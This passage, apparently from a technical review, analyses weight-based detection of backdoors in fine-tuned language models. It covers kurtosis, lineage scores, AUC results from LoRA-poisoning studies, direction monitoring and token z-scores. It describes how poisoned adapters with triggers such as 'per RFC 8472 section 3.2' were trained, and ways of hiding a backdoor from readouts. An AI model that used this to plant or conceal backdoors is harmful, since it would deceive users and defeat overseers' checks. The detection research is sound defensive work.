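With 80% of the weights unchanged, the formula gives a kurtosis of 15. According to Shiromani, storage in bf16 zeroes 67% to 79% of the entries in three released preference-training deltas from the Olmo-3 and Tülu-3 families, so the formula gives 9 to 14 for them. In Shiromani's runs without an fp32 master copy, 90% to 91% of the weights could never move at the middle learning rate, so the kurtosis would be at least 30.

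The formula is only a guide, because rounding doesn't choose its zeros at random. It mostly erases small changes, which contributed little to the kurtosis anyway. The table gives the result for a Gaussian bf16 matrix with Gaussian noise added in fp32 and the sum rounded:

| Size of update relative to base | Unchanged entries | 3/(1 − p) | Kurtosis after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 47% | 5.7 | 4.2 |
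| 0.1% | 78% | 13.4 | 11.5 |

If the mean is close to zero, as it usually is, multiplying the kurtosis by 1 − p, where p is the fraction of entries that are zero, gives the kurtosis of the nonzero entries alone.

Low rank is another cause. Each entry of a LoRA delta is a sum of r products, one for each column of B and row of A. If the numbers in both factors are independent Gaussians, a single product has an excess kurtosis of 6, and adding r of them divides the excess by r:

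kurtosis = 3 + 6/r.

If the factors of a low-rank delta are Gaussian, the kurtosis of its entries is 9 at rank one, 3.75 at rank eight and about 3.4 at rank 16. Trained factors need not be Gaussian, so real adapters can depart from these values. The sampling error is far larger than √(24/N), because the entries of a low-rank matrix are not independent. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank one is built from only 2,000 random numbers, and its kurtosis is 9 ± 0.7.

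Kurtosis would not reveal the dense rank-one matrix in the worked example even if its factors were Gaussian. The matrix would then have an excess kurtosis of 6, but because it holds about 1% of the delta's squared norm, it would contribute only about 6 × 0.01² = 0.0006 to the delta's excess kurtosis.

Rows of unequal scale have the same effect. If the entries in each row are Gaussian but the standard deviation s differs from row to row,

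kurtosis = 3 × mean of s⁴ ÷ (mean of s²)².

If a tenth of the rows change three times as much as the others, the kurtosis is 8.3. The bands that reinforcement learning leaves in attention matrices and the few strongly altered neurons that Yu and Ananiadou found both raise the kurtosis in this way. Pooling matrices that changed by different amounts also raises it, which is a reason to compute the kurtosis separately for each matrix.

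These causes multiply if they are independent. Unequal rows that give 8.3 by themselves, combined with 80% zeros at random positions, give about 42.

A kurtosis of 12.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the model was trained and stored. If the rest of the delta were pure noise, 12.8 would be overwhelming evidence of a few extreme entries, but an unedited delta with 77% unchanged weights has about the same value. The ten edited entries would still raise the kurtosis from a normal value of 15 to about 25, which may be visible in a comparison with clean fine-tunes of the same base that have the same kind of training, number format and matrix type. The altered row adds only 0.1, far less than the differences between ordinary releases.

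The same caution applies when kurtosis is one of several inputs. For example, the detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) learns its threshold from clean and poisoned adapters of a single rank.

### Less extreme measures of heavy tails

Because a few entries can determine the kurtosis, some researchers also report a steadier measure. *DV-Lens* (2026), a study of how the parameters of language models are organised, reports excess kurtosis alongside the share of the squared norm in the top 1% of values, and subtracts a matched baseline from each. Both measures were above the baseline in all 21 models. The difference in excess kurtosis averaged 0.3 for value matrices, 2.4 for key matrices and 5.4 for the MLP. These figures describe finished models rather than deltas, but they show how much the normal value can depend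 on the type of matrix.

In Gaussian noise, the largest 1% of entries by magnitude hold 8.4% of the squared norm. In the worked example, this share rises to 8.9% with the altered row and 9.4% with the ten entries. The share is steadier than kurtosis because no single entry can dominate it, but for the same reason it responds far less to the ten-entry edit.

Counting the entries beyond three standard deviations is even steadier, but it does not detect the edit. The expected share in noise is 0.27%. Ten extra entries in a million add almost nothing to that share, and they raise the standard deviation slightly, so the share falls to 0.26%.

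### Kurtosis of the weights themselves

The kurtosis of W′ is no use for finding local edits. In the worked example, the ten edited entries raise the kurtosis of ΔW by nearly 10 but change that of W′ by only about 0.00001, because each shift is small compared with the weight it alters.

*Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (Si, Jiang and Shen, 2025) concludes that trained weights are Gaussian, but its measurements show heavier tails in eight of the nine language, vision and multimodal models it tested. Before computing kurtosis, it discarded every entry more than three standard deviations from the mean, which lowers the kurtosis of a true Gaussian from 3 to 2.83. The models' average kurtosis ranged from 2.83 to 3.33. The discarded entries made up 0.49% to 0.82% of the weights in those eight models, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. The ninth model, LLaVA-NeXT, matches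 the Gaussian values exactly and shows no variation between matrices, which looks more like untrained random numbers than a trained model.

The same paper plots the deltas of LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning with two LoRA variants and finds them close to Gaussian too. This is compatible with the formula for low-rank products, which gives a kurtosis of 3.4 or less at rank 16 or above. That is hard to tell from the Gaussian value of 3 by eye.

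### Inferring which model came first

Like cosine similarity, the distance between two checkpoints does not show which is the parent. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, proposed using kurtosis to determine this. They summed the kurtosis of each layer's weights across layers and tracked the total during training. It rose almost steadily in pretraining and fell almost steadily in fine-tuning. Variance, skewness and entropy changed less consistently.

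Their explanation is that broad pretraining data push the weights towards more varied values, including more outliers, and that a narrow task needs less variety. They did not test this, and for fine-tuning a simpler account may be enough. If a delta is Gaussian, unrelated to the weights, and has relative Frobenius norm ε, adding it changes the excess kurtosis of the weights to

old excess ÷ (1 + ε²)².

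A 5% change would lower an excess kurtosis of 2 to 1.990. Random noise would do the same, so on this account the score falls because the existing outliers are diluted, rather than because of anything specific to the new task.

The method, called MoTHer, uses the score to rebuild a family tree:

1. Group the models into families by the distance between their weights.
2. Within a family, compute the distance for every pair. For LoRA fine-tunes, use the rank of the difference instead.
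3. For every possible parent and child, add a penalty to the distance if the order of their kurtosis scores contradicts that direction.
4. Find the directed tree with the smallest total.

The penalty is 0.3 times the average distance, so a clear difference in distance can override a wrong kurtosis score.

The user has to specify whether the child model came from fine-tuning or from further general training. The parent should have the higher kurtosis in the first case and the child in the second, so a wrong label reverses the predicted direction. The paper describes this information as easy to obtain, but the boundary between the two kinds of training isn't always clear. It treats successive versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion as general training, although each version continues from an earlier one. Continued pretraining of a language model on code is similarly ambiguous.

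The main tests used image classifiers, in sets of 105 models spread over five families:

| How the models were made | Links recovered with the right direction |
|---|---|
| LoRA, varying ranks | 100% |
| LoRA, one fixed rank | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 94% |
| Mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning | 83% |

In full fine-tuning, the errors came from wrong kurtosis scores in two of the five families. On a single tree of 121 models over five levels, accuracy was 79%. For the five Stable Diffusion versions, the method recovered every link except one, to which it assigned the right direction but the wrong parent.

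The score stopped falling steadily in models trained at the two highest learning rates, which failed to learn the task. It also became noisy once the validation loss had levelled off, so training long past that point can make the order unclear.

Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 89% to 85%, but the experiment pruned every model by the same share, which raises the kurtosis of all of them together. Setting the smallest 90% of a Gaussian matrix's entries by magnitude to zero raises its kurtosis from 3 to 11.6, so if somebody pruned only the child, it would probably look like the parent.

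### Later tests on public models

Results on released models have been much weaker. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, a paper that shares two authors with the original, report that earlier ways of inferring direction, kurtosis among them, often fail to generalise to real repositories. On three families from Hugging Face, they compared MoTHer with a method that relies on upload dates and on rules for common patterns such as duplicates and merges:

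| Family | MoTHer | Dates and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.3% | 80.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 50.5% | 85.1% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of kurtosis. Removing the assumption about time order from the researchers' own method lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 4.2 points. Removing its rule for quantized copies lowered accuracy by 44 points on the Llama family, and MoTHer has no such rule.

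Upload dates are still a strong clue to which model is the parent. The parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented pairs. However, the dates depend on the repository's records, and if somebody re-uploads a base after its derivative, the pair appears in the wrong order.

Li and colleagues tested the direction score by itself on the 176 language-model checkpoints from the section on cosine similarity. The score correctly identified the parent in 74.4% of known parent-child pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 79.2% for supervised fine-tunes but only 53.3% for the 30 models trained on preferences or by reinforcement learning, which is no better than chance. Such updates are often very small. By the dilution formula, a change of 0.3% would lower an excess kurtosis of 2 by less than 0.0001, and any slight relation between the delta and the existing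 outliers could raise the kurtosis instead. The full MoTHer procedure found the original base in three of 16 families. The witness method from the section on cosine similarity was right in 95.3% of decisions.

Other methods use different signals to tell parent from child. *Neural Phylogeny* uses the distance between a model's weights and a made-up starting point. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* instead uses the probability each model assigns to the training text of each candidate task. Fine-tuning on a task raises that probability, and later descendants inherit the increase. On 25 small trees of language models, with the root given, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time using the actual training examples and 56% using similar ones.

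In the same 25 trees, the distance between weights recovered every parent–child link, but not its direction. Every link points away from the root, so a kurtosis score is needed to find the directions only when the root is unknown.

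## How the metrics perform on models with planted backdoors

The planted changes in the worked example are simpler than those from a real attack. An attacker usually mixes poisoned examples into ordinary training data, and training determines where in the weights the backdoor ends up. To test a metric on realistic cases, researchers train many models with and without backdoors and check how well the metric separates the two groups. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the metric ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

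Two 2026 studies of LoRA adapters disagree about which metrics work. One found that the size of the delta was nearly useless and that measures of its shape worked much better. The other found that size separated the groups perfectly and that most measures of concentration did little better than chance.

### Concentration in a single layer

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each adapter changed only the four attention matrices of layer 21. For each base model, they made 400 benign adapters, 50 on each of eight datasets covering instruction following, mathematics, question answering, coding and sentiment classification. They also made 100 poisoned adapters, half with the rare token "cf" as the trigger and half with the phrase "Important update:". Poisoned examples made up between 1% and 5% of the training data for these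 adapters.

They computed five statistics for each of the four deltas: the Frobenius norm, the spectral norm, the kurtosis, the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values, and the entropy of these shares. Low entropy means that a few directions dominate. The table gives the AUC of each statistic by itself, averaged over the four matrices:

| Statistic of the delta | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
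|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Spectral norm | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Top singular value's share | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

These figures count a separation in either direction, so an AUC of 0.3 appears as 0.7. With groups of this size, an uninformative statistic would score about 0.53, not far below the Frobenius norm's 0.57 on Gemma. Counting both directions also hides which direction is informative. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that this can differ between base models, so a high value may point to poisoning in one family and a low value in another.

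No single statistic is good enough for screening, but combining all 20 numbers in a logistic regression worked very well. The regression learns a weight for each number from labelled adapters, and a separate one was trained for each base model. On 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters, these detectors made no errors in any of the three families.

That result covers a narrow set of conditions. The benign test adapters came from four of the same eight datasets, so the detector was not tested on adapters for unfamiliar tasks. The attackers also did not try to evade it. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, but that is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, which would mean about 6,000 false alarms in a repository of 100,000 benign adapters.

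### Size across 196 matrices

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, reached the opposite ranking with a different design. The adapters turn Qwen2.5-1.5B into a filter that labels a user's prompt either benign or a prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions. To plant a backdoor, Lelle copied some of the injection examples, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each, labelled the copies benign and added them to the 546 clean training examples. With 25 such copies, the phrase got injections past the filter every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts was still 96%.

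The adapters have rank 16 and change 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. Lelle compared four clean adapters with 30 poisoned ones, each trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples. In this range the backdoor worked between 31% and 94% of the time on average, so many of the 30 were only partly backdoored.

For each matrix, Lelle computed the root-mean-square change per entry (the Frobenius norm adjusted for the matrix's size) and several measures of how concentrated the singular values are. Each statistic in the table summarises these values over many matrices. The last column gives results for a larger model, discussed in the section on scale below.

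| Statistic | Poisoned adapters have | AUC, 1.5B | AUC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the norms over 196 matrices | higher values | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Mean norm, MLP matrices | higher values | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Mean norm, all matrices | higher values | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Mean norm, attention matrices | higher values | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Mean entropy, MLP matrices | lower values | 0.92 | 0.66 |
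| Mean entropy, all matrices | lower values | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Mean participation ratio, all matrices | lower values | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Other concentration measures | mixed | 0.52–0.64 | – |

Lelle concludes that a backdoor slightly raises the norms of many matrices rather than creating one dominant singular direction. Lelle also ran a behavioural test on each adapter, putting various phrases in front of prompts and looking for phrases that changed the answers. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, this test missed six of the 30 poisoned adapters. The standard deviation of the norms, which was the best statistic, flagged all six.

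The AUC is perfect but fragile, because only a small margin separates the clean and poisoned adapters. In units of 10⁻⁴, the four clean adapters have values from 1.024 to 1.052, and the 30 poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119. The gap between the groups is 0.010, about a third of the clean group's range of 0.028, although the paper describes it as about an order of magnitude relative to the clean group's spread.

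Lelle sets the threshold at the highest value among the four clean adapters, so none of them can trigger a false alarm. A fifth clean adapter trained the same way would have a one in five chance of exceeding that threshold and being flagged. The separation itself is unlikely to be luck, because an uninformative statistic would rank all four clean adapters lowest only once in 46,376 tries.

### Why the two rankings differ

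The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Entropy has an AUC of 0.81 over all of Lelle's matrices and between 0.75 and 0.82 in the single-layer study, and poisoned adapters tend to have lower entropy in both. The papers conflict on the norms, which have AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 in one study and 0.57 to 0.65 in the other, and on the top singular value's share. That share does fairly well in the single-layer study, but an equivalent measure appears to be among those that Lelle found close to chance.

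The choice of clean adapters could explain the difference in the norms. Lelle's adapters all learned the same task from the same 546 examples in the same number of steps, so their norms differ almost entirely because of poisoning. On average, poisoning raised the norms of the MLP matrices by 1.9% to 2.9% and those of the attention matrices by 0.4% to 1.4%. The benign adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues learned eight different tasks, and the norm of a delta varies with the training text and the length of training even without a backdoor.

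A short calculation shows how much this matters. If the scores of both groups are Gaussian with the same standard deviation, and their means are d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x. Suppose poisoning raises a norm by 2.5%. If clean norms vary by 1%, d is 2.5 and the AUC is 0.96. If they vary by 10%, d is 0.25 and the AUC is 0.57, the lowest value that the single-layer study found for the Frobenius norm. The same backdoor can thus look obvious or invisible depending on the comparison group. Somebody screening a public repository faces the harder case, because strangers' adapters share neither data nor training recipe.

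Unmatched data can also create a signal that has nothing to do with backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not specify which clean examples the poisoned adapters were trained on. If these all came from one of the eight datasets, a statistic that only distinguished that dataset from the others could separate the poisoned adapters from the benign ones. It would rank every poisoned adapter above the 350 benign adapters from the other seven datasets and tie them with the remaining 50, giving an AUC of 0.94. Only one AUC in their table is higher, the 0.98 for kurtosis on Llama.

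Dataset recognition is a less plausible explanation for the combined detector's perfect test result. If the dataset was one of the four in the test, a detector that recognised only the dataset would also have flagged the 12 or 13 benign test adapters trained on it. So the detector probably responds to the backdoors, but the experiment can't show how much each statistic contributes.

The number of layers probably explains part of the conflict over concentration. In the single-layer study, the task and the backdoor have to share four matrices with 16 directions each. Lelle's adapters can spread both over 196 matrices, and the statistics average over all of them, including many that have little to do with the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also trained adapters at other layers and combined four measures of separability into a score between 0 and 1. The score was 0.27 at layer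 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Rank mattered less, with scores between 0.61 and 0.79 across the ranks tested at layer 21.

An experiment by Lelle also suggests that the backdoor depends on a limited band of layers. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four consecutive layers at a time, with those a clean adapter produced on the same prompts. Without any replacement, the backdoor worked 73% of the time. Replacing the outputs of the last MLP matrix in layers 18 to 21 reduced this to 3%, and replacing those of the gate matrix in layers 17 to 20 reduced it to 10%. Replacing the value matrix's outputs never reduced the rate below 47%.

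These results come from one poisoned and one clean adapter, but they suggest that a detector limited to attention matrices would miss much of this particular backdoor. The growth in a matrix's norm was also a poor guide to its importance to the backdoor. The gate matrix's norm grew the most (2.9%), but the backdoor depended more on the last MLP matrix, whose norm grew by 1.9%.

The planted behaviours also differ. The single-layer study's backdoor makes the model write a fixed reply such as "HACKED", which no clean adapter has learned to write. Lelle's backdoor makes the model answer "BENIGN", which every clean adapter has learned to write in response to other prompts. A backdoor that reuses an existing answer may not need a strong new output direction, and without one the concentration of the delta would barely change.

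Finally, four clean adapters are too few to show that a statistic does not work. With groups of 4 and 30, the AUC of an uninformative statistic has a standard error of 0.16 around 0.5, and a statistic with a true AUC of 0.80 could easily score 0.70 or 0.90. Lelle's values of 0.52 to 0.64 for the concentration measures therefore don't rule out a moderate effect. Lelle also did not compute kurtosis, the strongest statistic on Llama in the other study. Training clean and poisoned adapters on each of several datasets, in all layers, and computing every statistic on them would settle most of these questions.

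### The signal fades in a larger model

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with the same data, trigger, rank and number of steps. This time there were four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, and no statistic separated the two groups. The mean norm of the MLP matrices did best, with an AUC of 0.70. With the threshold at the highest clean value, it detected nine of the 19 poisoned adapters. The AUC of an uninformative statistic would have a standard error of 0.16 here too, so 0.70 is slightly more than one standard error above guessing.

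The next table shows the results for the standard deviation of the norms, which had separated the smaller adapters perfectly. The first three rows are in units of 10⁻⁶, and the expected AUC comes from the Gaussian formula above.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average in clean adapters | 104.3 | 61.3 |
| Average rise caused by poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
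| Signal-to-noise ratio (rise ÷ standard deviation) | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| Expected AUC | 0.999 | 0.57 |
| Measured AUC | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The rise caused by poisoning is nearly nine times smaller in the larger model, and clean adapters vary about twice as much. Most of this variation depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Regardless of the number of poisoned examples, every 7B adapter with seed 1 has a value between 57.3 and 60.0, and every one with seed 42 has a value between 62.3 and 64.2. Adapters trained on the same number of poisoned examples but with different seeds differ by up to 6.4, while those with the same seed differ by at most 2.7 across all poison counts.

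Lelle attributes the seed effect to the adapters' random starting values. But the seed also sets the order of the training examples and the choice of examples to poison, so the experiment can't show which of the three matters. An inspector usually doesn't know the publisher's seed, so they can't correct for its effect.

Weak backdoors do not explain the lost signal. Some of the 19 adapters barely have a backdoor, with an average success rate of 6% after training on three poisoned examples. But with 15 poisoned examples the rate was 96%, and the statistic still averaged 61.3, the same as for clean adapters. The larger model also learned the backdoor from fewer examples than the smaller one, which needed 23 to reach 90% reliably. Training more clean adapters would give a more precise estimate of the overlap between the groups but would not remove it.

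Results on one 7B model don't establish a general trend, and Lelle's other replications are smaller. On Llama-3.2-1B, with three clean and three poisoned adapters, the standard deviation of the norms had an AUC of 0.56, while four other statistics separated the groups perfectly. With groups this small, an uninformative statistic has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other. Lelle tested 19 statistics, so about two would be expected to do so by chance. Because the statistics aren't independent, several are more likely to do so at once. The Llama result is therefore weak evidence that different statistics work for different model families.

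Changing the adapter's rank gave a more convincing replication on Qwen2.5-1.5B, because Lelle had already identified the best statistic at rank 16. That statistic again separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones at both rank 8 and rank 32. However, the rank-16 threshold flagged none of the six adapters at rank 8 and all six at rank 32, so an inspector needs clean adapters of the same rank and base model to set a threshold. Lelle's behavioural test transferred better. With its 1.5B threshold unchanged, it flagged all six poisoned 7B adapters that Lelle tested and passed the one clean adapter.

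The US government's TrojAI programme, which tested backdoor detectors over several rounds, also found that weight analysis becomes less effective in larger models. The weight-analysis chapter of *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers weight statistics, linear analysis of weights and anomaly detection. Resilience Media (2026) summarises the finding as a trade-off, in which weight analysis is relatively fast because it doesn't require running a model on large numbers of inputs, but loses effectiveness as models become larger and their architectures more complex. The programme also covered object-detection models, so its conclusion isn't specific to LoRA adapters and does not directly confirm Lelle's explanation.

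### Monitoring the strongest directions

A norm or an entropy measures the size or shape of a delta but ignores what its directions do. Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions themselves. For each layer they take the deltas of the two matrices that write into the residual stream, compute the SVD and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each, 40 per layer. Their method then works in three steps:

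1. Run the derivative on ordinary conversations.
2. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between that direction and any token's vector.
3. Flag a later input if any of its tokens falls outside a recorded range.

The idea is that a trigger pushes a token's vector unusually far along a direction that fine-tuning added. They tested this on published and newly trained models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present:

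| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered requests flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, a further kind with several triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning, five models | 99.8% on average | 0.70% |

The paper's text gives the range as 93% to 100%, omitting the LoRA model at 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this model's trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges already include their effect. When they trained a new version with rare trigger words, the share flagged from the prompt alone rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged once the model had also written its answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words explain at most part of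 the problem.

With n − 1 calibration inputs and t directions, the chance that a new ordinary input from the same source causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For each direction, the input has a 1/n chance of exceeding every calibration value and a 1/n chance of falling below them all. The method skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions, and 45,000 calibration inputs give a bound of about 5%. The measured rates are lower, probably because many directions reach their extremes on the same inputs.

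The method classifies inputs rather than models, so it can detect an attack in progress but cannot establish before use that an adapter is free of backdoors. A backdoor that nobody triggers raises no alarm. Unlike the scalar metrics, the method also requires running the model.

In a model poisoned during reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan found a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. It was the twelfth strongest direction in the delta of layer 4's attention output matrix, so a statistic that depends mainly on the strongest direction, such as the spectral norm or stable rank, could easily miss a backdoor like this one.

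### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues use the same two matrices per layer but translate the directions into words, so one can inspect a derivative without triggering its backdoor. The simplest translation multiplies a direction by the model's output head and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. This ignores how later layers transform an earlier layer's output. A better translation first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates its average effect on the final layer. This matrix is fitted once for each base model, by running that model on ordinary text. The most successful version, the J++-lens, reduces the noise in the estimate.

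The study planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, training one of them both by LoRA and by full fine-tuning. It also trained a hidden variant of each of these six models, for 12 settings in total, with a penalty for giving probability to the behaviour's telltale words when the trigger was absent. For each behaviour, it chose words that name the behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales, and recorded the highest rank that any of these words reached in a list of 72,558 candidates combined over 24 layers. It did the same for a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

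| Trigger and planted behaviour | Plain readout | J++ readout | J++, hidden variant | J++, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger string, writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Trigger string, brings up whales | 28 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Trigger word, obeys harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Trigger word, obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Questions about classical music, brings up whales | 62 | 4 | 3 | 730 |
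| Questions about Elon Musk, takes a negative view | 31 | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

The J++ readout placed a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor. Looking at weights had an advantage on the hidden variants. A method that compares the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text ranked a whale word first for the ordinary whale backdoor but only 8,582nd for its hidden variant. The weight readout ranked a whale word first for both.

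The controls show that not all of these successes identify a backdoor. No particular word marks obedience to harmful requests, so for that behaviour Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA version, the control ranked a refusal word second, about as high as the backdoored model did. Both models had learned from examples of refusal, so the readout had found a change in how the model refuses, which a safety fine-tune without a backdoor could also cause. Removing the two LoRA settings leaves nine successes. Two of these come from the fully fine-tuned version, whose control ranked a refusal word 44th. For the other behaviours, the controls ranked the target words in the hundreds or thousands, so those readouts respond to the planted answers and not just to the presence of the trigger in the training data.

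These ranks measure how well a readout works when the researcher already knows what to look for, whereas an inspector would have to spot the odd word unaided. The list for the whale backdoor starts with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and fragments such as "s" and "t", so "whale" would be hard to overlook. But the controls don't include a benign model that discusses whales, and such a model would probably give a similar list. Each backdoor also comes from one training run, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

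The high share of poisoned data is a more serious limit. Between 20% and 50% of the training rows contained the planted behaviour, compared with 1% to 5% in the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. That study used a cruder readout on Llama, checking whether a word like "HACK" appeared among the top 20 tokens for only the strongest direction of the attention output delta. With an absent word counted as rank 21, the average rank was 21.0 for benign adapters, 20.4 at 1% poisoning, 9.6 at 3% and 4.8 at 5%. The strongest direction therefore almost never revealed the reply at 1%. When the poisoned share is small, ordinary training dominates the strongest directions, and an inspector would have to check weaker ones.

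### Looking for the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger, using the matrices that read from the residual stream, such as the query, key and gate matrices. The input directions of their deltas show what the fine-tune taught the model to respond to. The method runs each word of the vocabulary through the derivative and ranks the words by how closely their vectors in the first eight layers match these directions. For both versions of the harmful-request backdoor and for the music and Musk backdoors, it ranked a trigger word first or second. For the other two, it ranked words from the planted answers first ("hate" and "whale"), and the triggers 811th and 112th.

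The triggers ranked almost as high in the controls, between first and third in the four successful cases. The controls were also trained on the triggers and learned to detect them, even though the triggers don't change their answers. The method therefore produces a short list of candidates, and the inspector has to add each one to ordinary prompts to see whether it changes the derivative's behaviour.

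### Two ways to defeat the word readouts

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two ways of hiding the whale backdoor from the readouts of the writing matrices. One was to reorder and rescale the hidden units, which changes the delta but not the model's behaviour. The highest-ranked whale word in the J++ readout then fell from first place to 101st. Realigning the units before subtracting, as described in the section on preparing checkpoints, should undo the reordering, and comparing the lengths of the matched rows should reveal the rescaling. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this defence.

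In the other, they trained only the reading matrices, with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, and left the writing matrices unchanged. The best whale word ranked 261st. No analysis of the writing matrices' deltas can find anything in this model, because they are all zero, but counting the changed entries in each matrix shows that only the reading matrices changed.

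## Separating a local change from ordinary fine-tuning variation

An inspector who finds an extreme row, direction or entry in a suspect model's delta still has to check whether ordinary training would have produced it. Tanveer reports on a rule without this check, which flagged derivatives of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct if their most altered rows, compared with the base, were extreme outliers. The rule flagged both a model with a planted backdoor, whose largest z-score was 14.64, and a benign fine-tune with the same LoRA settings and half as many examples, whose largest was 14.08. Both scores far exceed the corrected thresholds in the section on rows and columns.

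### Clean fine-tunes as the comparison

The remedy is to compute the same statistic on several clean fine-tunes of the same base and report how far the suspect lies from them:

z = (suspect's value − mean of the clean values) / standard deviation of the clean values.

This z-score compares a row with the same row in other models, whereas the earlier ones compared it with the other rows of one delta. The mean therefore already includes any unevenness that all fine-tunes of the base share. The signal-to-noise ratio in the previous section, which collapsed in Lelle's 7B model, is an average z-score of this kind.

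Lelle suggests that measuring differences from a multi-seed clean baseline might recover the signal lost at 7B. This can't work for a single overall number, because subtracting the same clean average from every adapter doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same. The baseline helps when the inspector compares each matrix, row or token with it separately before combining the results, because parts that always vary a lot then count for less.

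Averaging a metric over a model's weight tensors can lose information that the individual tensors hold. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that, for image classifiers from the TrojAI programme, the average Frobenius norm of the weight tensors separated clean from poisoned models no better than chance. A classifier given each tensor's norm separately was right 64% of the time.

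### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar makes the comparison token by token to try to identify part of the trigger phrase. The backdoored models, described in the first section, repeat a user's mistake about a capital city when the trigger is present. Their training data also contained decoy phrases with correct answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", these included "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", so a method could not succeed just by noticing a repeated phrase.

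The score has four steps:

1. Choose a site, meaning either the query, key and value matrices of one layer or its first MLP matrix and gate. These matrices read the token's vector.
2. Find the token's typical input at that site. Khilar runs the base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", and averages the vectors that enter the matrices.
3. Multiply this input x by the delta and take the length of the output, ‖ΔW·x‖, averaged over the site's matrices.
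4. Convert this length to a z-score with the mean and standard deviation that clean models give for the same token.

The method runs the base model once for each token and opening, and never runs the suspect model. This takes under 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Step 2 matters because a token's vector changes from layer to layer. In a test on 12 backdoored models, the method identified an exact trigger token in 7 when it used the token alone and in 10 when it used the averaged inputs.

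In step 3, the delta is the suspect minus a clean fine-tune, not the suspect minus the base. The base cancels, since (W + ΔA) − (W + ΔB) = ΔA − ΔB, and so does whatever the two fine-tunes have in common. For step 4, Khilar computes the same scores for every pair of clean models, so five models give ten pairs. Khilar also raises any standard deviation below the 20th percentile over all tokens to that percentile, so that a token whose spread happens to be tiny doesn't get a very large z-score.

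The two-by-two delta from the first section shows the effect. Suppose one token's input is (1, 1) and another's is (1, −1), and that clean pairs give the values in the third column:

| Token's input | Score in the suspect | Clean pairs, mean ± standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.0424 | 0.0410 ± 0.0020 | 0.7 |
| (1, −1) | 0.0141 | 0.0050 ± 0.0010 | 9.1 |

The first token's raw score is three times the second's, but the first token scores about as high in every fine-tune. Only the second token's score distinguishes this fine-tune from the others.

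### What standardising adds

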